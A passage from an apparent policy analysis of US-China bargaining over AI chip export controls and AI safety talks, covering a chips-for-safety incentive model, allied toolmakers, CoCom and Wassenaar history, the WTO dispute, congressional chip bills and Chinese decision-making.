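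Some people who want tougher chip controls also support keeping chip trade separate from the safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would tighten the controls to maximise the American lead and leave them out of the talks. He would still seek agreements that limit Chinese AI development in exchange for more modest limits on American capabilities.

Another objection to selling chips in exchange for promises about safety testing is that the buyer gets the chips immediately but has to keep the promises for years. If Washington found a breach after six months, it could stop the next shipment but could not recover the chips already delivered. The extra computing power might also make the buyer's models more dangerous before anyone knew whether the buyer was keeping its promises.

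Rewarding safety measures with chips could also delay later ones, because a government that receives chips for testing its models has a reason to put off the next precaution until the other side offers something in return. Both governments did something similar in 2025, when they imposed export controls and then lifted them in return for concessions.

The most practical worry is that a trade dispute could stop a conversation about emergencies. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion in Geneva drifted into politics and trade. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power, and three days later Xi still called for more communication on AI risk. This suggests that keeping safety talks separate from trade has helped, but the evidence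 is weak because the public cannot tell whether the chip rule delayed a meeting.

AI safety talks and chip trade are also less separate than they look, because Bessent and He handle both trade and AI, and Bessent's Treasury helped write the November chip rule. Officials who negotiate both tariffs and AI incidents can trade concessions between the two without recording it. Having a technical agency run the incident channel would make that harder, but the agency's staff would need direct access to senior officials.

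### How Beijing connects the two

Chinese officials object to chip controls and American-led AI groupings on much the same grounds. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes both "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. On this view, a country that blocks another's access to computing power is violating a principle of AI governance, so it can hardly exclude chip controls from AI governance talks.

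Beijing repeated part of this argument in November 2026, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed circles in AI, though she did not mention chips (Yicai, 2026). In September her colleague Guo Jiakun had called the AI dialogue a natural part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua. A Chinese negotiator could easily argue that chip controls violate all three principles.

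However, Beijing does not seem to have officially required relief from chip controls before it would talk about AI risk. It agreed to the dialogue and the channel while the 2022 controls remained in force. Guo also described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, which gives China a reason to talk to Washington without relying on it. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

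Asia Times (2026) reported in July that many Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its export controls whatever happened in the talks, and thought that further curbs would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, a promise of chips would be worth little to Beijing, which would expect Washington to break it.

The American government does not seem eager for a bargain either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A chips-for-safety deal needs an American president who wants binding safety commitments enough to offer chips in return. He would probably have to accept some commitments himself.

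### How much safety a chip supply could buy

A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose the United States provides China with computing power worth v each quarter, as long as China keeps a safety promise that costs it g a quarter. If China breaks the promise, the United States has a probability q each quarter of finding out and ending the supply for good. Let w be the weight China puts on the next quarter relative to the present one.

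Keeping the promise is worth (v − g)/(1 − w). Breaking it is worth v/(1 − w + wq), because China saves the cost but risks losing the supply. China does at least as well by keeping the promise if

g ≤ v × wq/(1 − w + wq)

With w at 0.9 and a 10% chance each quarter of discovering a violation, the chip supply can secure a promise that requires China to give up as much as 47% of the supply's value. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the limit falls to 15%. If Chinese substitutes halve the value of the American supply, the limit also halves. If Washington delivers all the chips on the first day, China has no later supply to lose, so the chips cannot secure any promise that requires China to give something up. But if a precaution protects China as much as anybody else, g is zero or less, and China has reason to take it without receiving any chips.

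The chance of discovery and the cost both depend on the promise. The table gives rough judgments.

| Chinese promise | Could Washington detect a breach? | Likely cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for extreme risks before release | Partly; outsiders can repeat some tests on published models | Low, since some Chinese laboratories already run such tests |
| Report serious incidents | Only if the incident spreads or leaks | Embarrassment, and exposure of weaknesses |
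| Keep licensed chips at declared sites | Fairly well, with visits or location checks | Foreign access to sensitive sites |
| Withhold the weights of models that fail an agreed test | Yes, because publication is public, though the result could be disputed | High, because open models help Chinese companies win users |
| Limit the size of training runs | Poorly, if China has undeclared data centres | Potentially very high |

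Singer's position fits the first promise best. He cites Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to Anthropic's. Andrade adds that China is writing national standards for AI safety much faster, and that its total for January to June 2025 equalled that of the three years before. Shared danger may therefore be enough to get better testing, and trading chips for it would be wasteful.

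Shared danger is much less likely to produce the last two promises. The Lima statement was easy to agree on because neither president wanted a computer to start a nuclear war. A limit on publishing models or on training would cost Chinese companies money, and some of the benefit would go to Americans. MacCarthy and Schonander leave such limits until the two sides have built some trust. That order is sensible, but a parallel process offers no way to get restraint from a government that doesn't already want it.

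The leverage Washington gains from supplying chips is harder to judge. Bessent's view that Chinese chips are years behind suggests it is considerable, but Beijing has discouraged companies from ordering H200s, so permission to buy more would gain Washington very little. Chinese companies smuggle or rent newer chips, so China clearly wants those. The leverage that the 2023 CNAS article describes therefore still exists for the best hardware, which Washington least wants to sell.

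Renting chips to Chinese developers would suit a trade better than selling them. Washington could let data centres rent out twice the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP to Chinese developers that allow an independent laboratory to test their strongest models, and renew the permission every quarter. A developer that stopped the tests would lose access at the end of the quarter, whereas it could keep purchased chips for years. Companies would make the commitment, so Beijing would not have to accept foreign inspectors in China, though it could still forbid the companies to take part.

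Any arrangement that lets a developer lose its rented computing power for breaking a testing agreement should stay separate from the channel for reporting incidents. If a developer could also lose that computing power for honestly reporting an accident, it would have a strong reason to say nothing.

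## Allies, third countries and multilateral agreements

Many of the data centres that rent chips to Chinese developers are in Southeast Asia, so a US-China deal on rented computing power would also need the host governments' cooperation. Sales also depend on other governments, because companies outside both countries make most of the key machines, memory and processors. The table lists the most important places and their own controls.

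| Place | What it supplies | Its own controls |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon; ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type | No sales of the most advanced machines to China; licences for many older ones since 2023 |
| Japan | Machines that coat, etch and clean silicon wafers, and many of the chemicals | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 |
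| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | None that matched the American limits on memory when those began in December 2024 |
| Taiwan | Most of the advanced processors | Licences for sales of controlled goods to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
| Malaysia | Data centres with foreign customers | Permits for sending American AI chips onward since July 2025 |

The United States and China have already bargained over a company in a third country. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to overrule decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and some carmakers had to cut production. The White House's terms for the US-China deal reached in South Korea include a Chinese promise to let those exports resume.

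### Pressure on the toolmakers

The Biden administration spent months trying to persuade its allies to join the chip controls of October 2022, then issued them without an agreement. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, called this "a down payment" to show that the United States would bear costs too. Benson's *Bargaining Chips* explains that allies had been easier to persuade on Russia because European governments agreed with Washington that they had to weaken Russia's war effort, but still saw China mainly as a customer.

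The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own export controls in 2023. They did not act entirely freely, since BIS claimed authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch had comparable rules, according to CSIS.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would add a deadline to this pressure. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment as tightly as it does. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) reports that the bill also covers Japan and mainly targets ASML's immersion machines, which are a generation behind the most advanced. A ban on servicing could hurt China sooner than a ban on sales, because the machines already in Chinese factories need regular maintenance. IO+'s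 *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

In late November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that a US bill to extend technology curbs on China was more likely to pass soon because its supporters had linked it to the annual defence bill. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the proposed curbs "extremely unwise" on 2 December and planned to raise them at the Group of 20 summit (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs*). If the bill passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the European Union. Yet in June the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The Dutch will evidently work with Washington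 on chips, but they want to decide for themselves what ASML may sell.

The bill's supporters reasonably complain that if American toolmakers lose Chinese orders to Dutch and Japanese rivals, China still gets its machines and the American companies lose the income. But Washington has weakened its case by offering China the H200 for a share of the revenue while asking the Dutch to give up sales for the sake of security. CSIS says that allies fear "holding the bag" if the United States changes course.

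Beijing can pressure the same countries. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, it restricted some exports to Japan. CSIS found that Chinese shipments of the restricted goods to Japan fell by 43% in the first two months, and shipments of rare earths fell by 78%.

### How CoCom worked

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies settled disputes over export controls in a standing committee, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in Paris in January 1950 and aimed to keep strategic goods from communist countries. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO could not match the Soviet bloc's numbers of troops and weapons, so it relied on better technology and had to protect that lead.

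CoCom had no legal force. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), part of a study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, the members probably never wrote down their basic understanding. They kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. The industrial list, which caused most of the arguments, had three levels. Members did not sell goods on the top level without the committee's permission. They could sell goods on the middle level up to a set quantity, and goods on the lowest level if they monitored the end use and reported the sale. American conditions for H200 sales likewise combine a quota with promises about end use.

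Every week the members considered requests for exceptions to the embargo, and a single objection was enough to block one. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests, approved 836 and rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 they rejected. Yet American companies accounted for 419 of the requests, more than a third, partly because they led the world in computers. Computers made up 63% of the value of the exceptions approved that year.

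The committee was supposed to decide within 18 days, but American reviews often took much longer. Some Europeans suspected the United States of delaying European companies to help its own. French officials complained that member countries blocked the sale of a product until their own industries could make it.

A CoCom member could override an objection by citing its national interest, but members did so only about 12 times in 30 years. American aid was one reason at first, because a 1951 law threatened to cut off aid to allies that sold embargoed goods. But by 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than American aid, and CoCom lasted almost four more decades, so fear of the Soviet Union probably mattered more. Exceptions also made the embargo easier to accept by allowing some sales.

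### China, from target to favoured customer

CoCom treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union during the Korean War, and treated the two equally from 1957. It introduced new, stricter rules in the late 1960s to slow China's nuclear weapons programme. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, counts 42 items under these rules, of which only computers remained by March 1975. In 1968 American delegates had opposed selling China any computer on the CoCom list, while Britain and Japan, which were building their own computer industries, wanted looser rules. Gong argues that competition for Chinese orders drove the members to relax the controls, and that they used CoCom to agree on how to do so.

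In the 1980s China got better terms than the Soviet Union because Western governments saw it as a counterweight to Moscow. From 1985 CoCom let members license 27 categories of goods for China without asking the others. West German officials had warned in 1979 that favouring China could break up the committee, but it survived the change. CoCom stopped relaxing its controls on China after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989.

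The worst known breach involved the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the electronic controls. Toshiba Machine described the machines as simpler models to get its export licence. An employee of the Japanese trading company that handled the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. American officials concluded that the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter. They may have overstated the effect, because the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

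Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and increased its own export penalties and licensing staff. Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from the American market for three years. CoCom could not punish anyone, and it relied on member governments to enforce its unanimous decisions through their own checks. In this case, the checks failed because Japanese officials believed a false description of the exports.

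### Wassenaar, where members decide alone

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, negotiators agreed on a successor in December 1995. The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each member decides for itself what to license. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) notes that members must also report certain sales and refusals involving countries outside the group.

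Unlike CoCom's members, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot veto one another's sales. But changes to its control lists still need everyone's agreement, so any member can keep a new technology off them. Under its founding document, the arrangement also targets no particular state, which makes it a poor fit for controls aimed at China.

Russia has used its power to block new entries on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The arrangement was already too slow for chips, since a new entry can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. CSIS also found that the number of new controls fell sharply after 2018, when a US law required the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to act quickly on its own against risks from emerging technologies. Russia therefore explains only part of the slowdown. Members still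 agree on small updates, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control.

Since 2024, many members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have written export controls that Russia blocked into their own laws, an approach known as "Wassenaar Minus One". These controls cover quantum computers and some equipment for making advanced chips. The European Union followed in September 2025. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) describes this as the EU's first such step without international consensus since Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States encourages countries to adopt matching controls by exempting those that do from some of its licence requirements.

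The Wassenaar Arrangement gives most suppliers common export control lists, but they have no joint procedure for exceptions. Chinese buyers can still seek an exception from one government after another. Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips, is not a member, though it follows the lists.

### A chip deal that both powers joined

The only multilateral agreement on chip trade that both the United States and China have joined is about tariffs. Under the Information Technology Agreement, concluded in Singapore in December 1996, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) abolished tariffs on computers, chips, chipmaking machines and telecoms equipment. China joined in 2003.

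The participants also had to give these zero tariffs to WTO members that stayed out. A country could therefore hope to export freely without opening its own market. To limit this, the agreement would take effect only if its participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in the products. The first 29 participants accounted for only roughly 83%, but others joined in time for tariff cuts to begin in July 1997.

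The 90% condition works because the deal fails if a large exporter stays out. Suppose the participants account for 93% of the trade. If an exporter with 5% leaves, the total drops to 88%, and nobody cuts tariffs. An exporter with 2% can leave and still benefit from the others' cuts, but it is too small for them to mind much.

Talks on adding newer products began in 2012. China wanted to leave out many of the products, and the other participants suspended the talks twice in 2013. In November 2014, at a summit in Beijing, the United States and China announced that they had agreed on which products to include. This restarted the wider talks but did not finish them, partly because South Korea wanted to add flat-panel displays and China refused. The final list left them out. In December 2015 more than 50 WTO members agreed to abolish tariffs on 201 further products, including newer kinds of chips.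 Annual trade in the 201 products was about $1.3 trillion.

The same method would not work for security controls, because a supplier that stays out of an embargo can defeat it, while a country that stays out of a tariff agreement only keeps its own market closed. Suppose China wants a third of the world's output of some machine, and suppliers with 90% of the output refuse to sell. The others could still provide 30% of what China wants, and the high prices they could charge would help them expand. Joining an embargo also means losing customers, whereas joining a tariff agreement brings new ones.

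Tariffs treat all buyers of a product alike, but export licences depend on who the buyer is. China charges no tariff on advanced processors, but that does not help a company that cannot get an American licence. The United States promised free trade in chips, but it has used a national security law to impose a 25% duty on H200s bound for China.

### The case at the World Trade Organization

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's main claims under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which are that the controls discriminate between countries, break the ban on export restrictions, and violate the rules on publishing trade measures and applying them fairly.

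A WTO case starts with consultations, and the complaining country can ask for a panel of judges if they fail. Washington let Taiwan join the consultations but refused Russia because of the war in Ukraine, according to the Taipei Times (2023). In early 2026 USTR still listed the case as pending, with no panel.

The United States would rely on Article XXI of the GATT for its defence. The article lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military and an "emergency in international relations". The United States holds that each country judges for itself whether the article applies. WTO panels have rejected that view, as Hong Kong pointed out in a separate dispute reported by Trade Law Daily (2024). A panel had also ruled against American steel tariffs three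 days before China filed its chip complaint.

The United States would have a better argument on chips than it had on steel. Advanced processors have military uses, and because the article covers indirect supply to a military, China's policy of military-civil fusion would help the American case. Controls on chips for shopping websites would be harder to defend. A ruling for China would change little, since Washington could again appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases.

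Beijing may also not want a ruling. In 2014 the WTO's judges found that China's export quotas on rare earths broke WTO rules. China had defended those quotas as conservation, but it now justifies its mineral controls on security grounds. A narrow reading of the security exception would threaten those controls too. While its complaint is unresolved, China can call the American rules illegal without that risk.

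### China's proposals for wider forums

China has also sought support at the United Nations. In 2021 it introduced a General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The United Nations reported a committee vote of 75 to 55 with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of participating countries supported it. The General Assembly adopted the latest version in early December 2026. According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the vote showed that abusing export controls and building a technological "iron curtain" were unpopular.

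The resolution is not binding. Yicai reports that it urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations and to protect developing countries' right to use technology peacefully. A government that considers its export controls legal can accept the first request without changing them. China can also defend its rare-earth licences as consistent with its obligations.

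In a separate vote on 25 November, a divided United Nations committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft, which passed with 79 countries in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

In July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and it is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, mainly for developing countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended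 the signing and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*).

The founding agreement's published aims of safe, fair and beneficial AI are broad and do not deal with chip licences. China is the only major maker of advanced chips or chip tools among the founders named in press reports. But Indonesia and Brazil are also among the five countries for which Washington tightened licensing in November. If American rules limit such buyers' data centres, China will find it easier to persuade them that the rules are unfair.

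### Whom to settle with first

Whether Washington should begin with Beijing or with its allies depends largely on whether a deal would loosen or tighten controls. If the two governments agreed that China could buy more of one type of lithography machine, the Dutch would still have to license it, but ASML would welcome the sales. The 2014 understanding on tariffs worked similarly, because most of the other participants already wanted the wider agreement. A deal to tighten controls needs the suppliers' consent first, because each would lose sales and could gain by selling what the others withheld.

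Agreeing with suppliers first also has a drawback. Beijing would see the agreement as a new CoCom, and its treatment of Japan shows that it can punish members one at a time. The suppliers could partly answer that objection by agreeing on what they will sell as well as what they won't, with published quantities and review dates. Such a list would be worth more to China than an American promise alone, because Washington cannot make promises for ASML or SK Hynix. It would also protect the Dutch from giving up sales that the United States later allows its own companies to make.

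A forum open to all countries is badly suited to setting a limit on chips, because most of its members would be buyers, and their votes would not oblige any supplier to sell. United Nations bodies also exclude Taiwan. The WTO includes Taiwan, the United States, China and all the main countries that make chipmaking tools, and its rules already require governments to publish their trade measures promptly. Members could agree to apply that duty strictly to export controls and to notify the third countries affected. This would prevent Washington from restricting a chip through private letters to companies, or Beijing from keeping one out through unpublished advice to buyers.

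## Who can commit each government

The American president has only partial control over what Nvidia may sell, and he cannot promise what ASML, a Dutch company, will sell. Congress can forbid a sale he has offered, a court can strike down its terms, and one of his departments can issue a rule that Beijing regards as a breach. Xi Jinping faces fewer formal obstacles, but his trade negotiators do not run all the agencies that decide whether a Chinese company may use a foreign chip.

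### What a president can do alone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad power over exports of dual-use goods, software and know-how. The Commerce Department exercises that power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Controls must serve national security or foreign policy, but the president largely judges what those purposes require. The act has no expiry date, unlike its predecessor, which lapsed several times while presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force.

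The act also exempts BIS from most of the rulemaking procedures that other agencies follow and from the usual lawsuits over rules. BIS often uses interim final rules, which take effect immediately and invite comments afterwards. The law firm Steptoe cites the 2019 Huawei listing and the October 2022 chip controls as examples. A president can therefore carry out a promise to China within days, and he or a successor can reverse it just as fast.

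A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce, can add a Chinese company to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. If Trump promised Xi a removal, any department on the committee could block it until he overruled that department.

A treaty would be more durable, but it needs 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. The Senate approved a tax treaty with China in the 1980s, but a treaty on chips would face a Senate in which both parties want tighter controls. Negotiating and approving it would also take far longer than the truce's latest extension, which was two months.

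Arms sales to Taiwan show what can happen when a document lacks the force of law. In a 1982 communiqué with China, the Reagan administration said it intended to reduce those sales gradually. But a law Congress passed in 1979 provides for selling Taiwan the arms it needs to defend itself, and the administration told senators that the communiqué was a statement of policy that could not override that law. The United States still sells arms to Taiwan, and China still cites the communiqué when it objects.

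### The chip bills in Congress

Congress came close to limiting chip sales in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. Weeks later, the H200 rule revived the idea in a weaker form. It requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

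In July 2026 the House added a stricter measure, the AI Overwatch Act, to its next defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. They had less success this time. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 9 December the House's final text included three of the chip bills, and Congress was on track to pass it within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Senators' doubts about whether Nvidia had complied with export controls had increased support for the package.

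The table shows the status of the bills on 9 December. Most of the terms come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

| Bill | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; covers remote access | In the House's final defence bill |
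| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad | In the House's final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Gives allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools | In the House's final defence bill; servicing would need US permission, after negotiators dropped an outright ban |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export control law to rented computing power | Passed by the House as a separate bill |
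| GAIN AI Act | Puts American chip buyers first | Left out of the 2025 defence bill |

Blackwell is the generation after the H200 and includes the B200. The January rule already leaves such chips under a presumption of denial, so the ban would mainly stop Trump from later deciding to allow their sale. In August 2025 he said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip.

The 30-day review gives Congress little power to block a licence. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has been able to block an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. It has a similar power over large arms sales but has never used it to stop one. When it tried in 2019 over sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. Still, a month's delay and a public debate could discourage a president from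 promising a licence at a summit.

The Chip Security Act would also take time to have any effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. One option is "periodic" audits, but Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. Nvidia has already taken a step in this direction, announcing on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

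BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so the November rule on remote access controls the chips instead. A data centre that already has its chips and keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions", in words quoted by Morrison Foerster. That threat is much less serious for an operator that does not need more chips. The House's separate bill would give BIS statutory authority over the renting itself, which the rule cannot easily control.

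Trump could veto the defence bill, as he did in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto nine days later. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains measures on intelligence, diplomacy, water projects and forests. If the chip bills do not pass, they lapse when a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, a week before the truce expires.

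A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2025 Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law while he negotiated with Beijing, well beyond the single 90-day extension it allowed. This would work less well for chips, because companies would know that they could be prosecuted under the next president for shipping banned chips, even if the current one had promised not to enforce the ban.

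Negotiators have to satisfy both the other government and their supporters at home, a problem the political scientist Robert Putnam described in a 1988 article on "two-level games". Suppose Trump would license up to 100,000 chips a quarter, Congress would tolerate 40,000, and China wants at least 30,000 in return for magnets. Only a deal between 30,000 and 40,000 would survive. If Trump promised 70,000, he would probably have to break his word, even if he had meant to keep it. But if Beijing believed that Congress would block anything above 40,000, his negotiators could hold out for 40,000 or fewer. Limits at home can therefore improve a negotiator's terms, but they would rule out any deal if China needed 50,000.

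### The government's share of the revenue

Just Security points out that the payments the US government attached to its chip licences may be unlawful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of licence applications.

The Supreme Court has strictly enforced the Constitution's ban on export taxes. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it depended on the value of the cargo and did not fairly match the exporter's use of the port. The government's 15% share of H20 revenue, agreed in August 2025, also depended on value and paid for no identifiable service. The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, but the companies could not sell the chips without the licences. It would have a better argument for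 chips that went straight from Taiwan to China, since the ban covers goods "exported from any State".

For the H200, the government collects its 25% as an import duty instead. The president has wide powers to impose import duties on security grounds, and a duty is not formally a licence fee. But a court might look at the duty's effect rather than its form, because chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. The chips also enter the country for testing, which makes it easier to argue that they are then exported from a state.

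A lawsuit may not come soon, because the company with the clearest right to sue would be the one that paid, and it would be suing the government that issues its licences. Nvidia has also stopped selling licensed H200s, so little money is at stake for now. The legal doubt still makes the offer less dependable for a Chinese buyer, since nobody knows whether officials would keep approving sales if a court ended the payments.

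Just Security suggests that the administration ask Congress to authorise published licence fees, and notes that the State Department already charges arms exporters a registration fee. Congress could authorise a modest charge to cover the cost of reviewing applications, but it could not authorise a 25% share, because the constitutional ban on taxing exports applies to Congress too.

### The November rule

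The Treasury and the president's National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, but BIS issued it because the 2018 act gives the Treasury no rule-making power. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

The departments had been arguing in public. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation over diverted Nvidia chips, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Three days later, Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Trump said that one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blowup", and called both views acceptable, according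 to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

Chinese officials could read the rule as the work of one faction, which Trump could overrule if they complained to him directly, or as deliberate pressure. AsiaOne notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings. *The Information* had reported before the release that a small group in the administration was working on such a rule, so that week's quarrel alone does not explain it. The remark by Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, about American agencies' "different practices" fits the faction reading better.

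Administration officials had also disagreed about what the existing American controls covered, and a promise to add no new ones means little if they cannot agree on that. On 31 May BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent need a licence, wherever the company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials then disputed whether there had ever been a gap. Part of the confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration stopped enforcing in May 2025 but did not formally repeal until November 2026. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in the meantime which parts of the rule still applied.

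### Who decides in Beijing

Xi leads the Communist Party, the armed forces and the Party commissions that direct economic and security policy. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who negotiates with Bessent, runs the office of the Party's economic commission and outranks the commerce minister. The legislature would have to approve a formal treaty, but it follows the Party leadership. A promise from Xi is therefore much more likely to win approval at home than one from Trump. Whether companies benefit depends on several agencies.

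| Body | Relevant powers | How it can limit a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Sets priorities and settles disputes between agencies | Can reverse a policy without a public vote |
| MOFCOM | Issues export licences, conducts trade talks and hosts end-use visits | Can delay licences, but does not control the rules for data centres |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | Guides industrial investment and energy-efficiency policy | Can favour Chinese chips in new data centres |
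| Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator | Oversees data and network security | Can question suppliers or warn companies against a product |
| Ministry of State Security | Investigates espionage | Can treat research on Chinese buyers as spying |

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China and could sell there without an American licence. Even if MOFCOM had promised Washington an open market for that chip, it might not have been able to keep the promise.

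China's security services also affect how American exporters check Chinese buyers. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, and state security officers raided Capvision, a consultancy that connected foreign clients with Chinese experts. American exporters often rely on outside researchers to find out who owns a Chinese customer and whom it supplies. MOFCOM can agree to an official visit, but its agreement does not protect private investigators who ask the same questions.

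Outsiders see little of how these agencies settle their differences, so it is hard to tell whether a government is divided or is delaying because it finds delay useful. The unpublished advice against buying H200s could reflect either.

The drive for self-reliance sets a firmer limit on what Chinese negotiators can offer. In October 2025, a week before Trump and Xi agreed on the truce, the Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. Chinese negotiators can accept imports that fill a temporary gap, but they would find it much harder to agree to stop subsidising Chinese chipmakers or to guarantee Nvidia a share of the market.

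This policy hurts Chinese AI companies. FDD noted in December 2025 that DeepSeek and others had reported struggling to improve their models because they lacked computing power. These companies would welcome a reliable American supply, but the planners see that reliability as part of the danger. If developers could count on Nvidia for five years, they would order less from Huawei, which needs the sales to pay for better chips. Beijing might therefore find a lasting American promise harder to accept than a temporary one.

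The Party congress in 2027 gives Xi a reason to avoid a crisis with Washington, but it may make officials more cautious. Xi is widely expected to win a fourth term, and The Straits Times reports that purges continue at the top of the Party. On 24 November 2026 China announced an investigation of a member of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, the fourth since the last congress. For an official in a licensing office, delaying a shipment of rare earths is probably safer than approving one that a superior later calls a security failure. The congress may also replace He Lifeng, who will be 72, well past the usual retirement age for senior leaders. His successor may not know about or accept his unwritten understandings with Bessent.

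### Two accounts of one meeting

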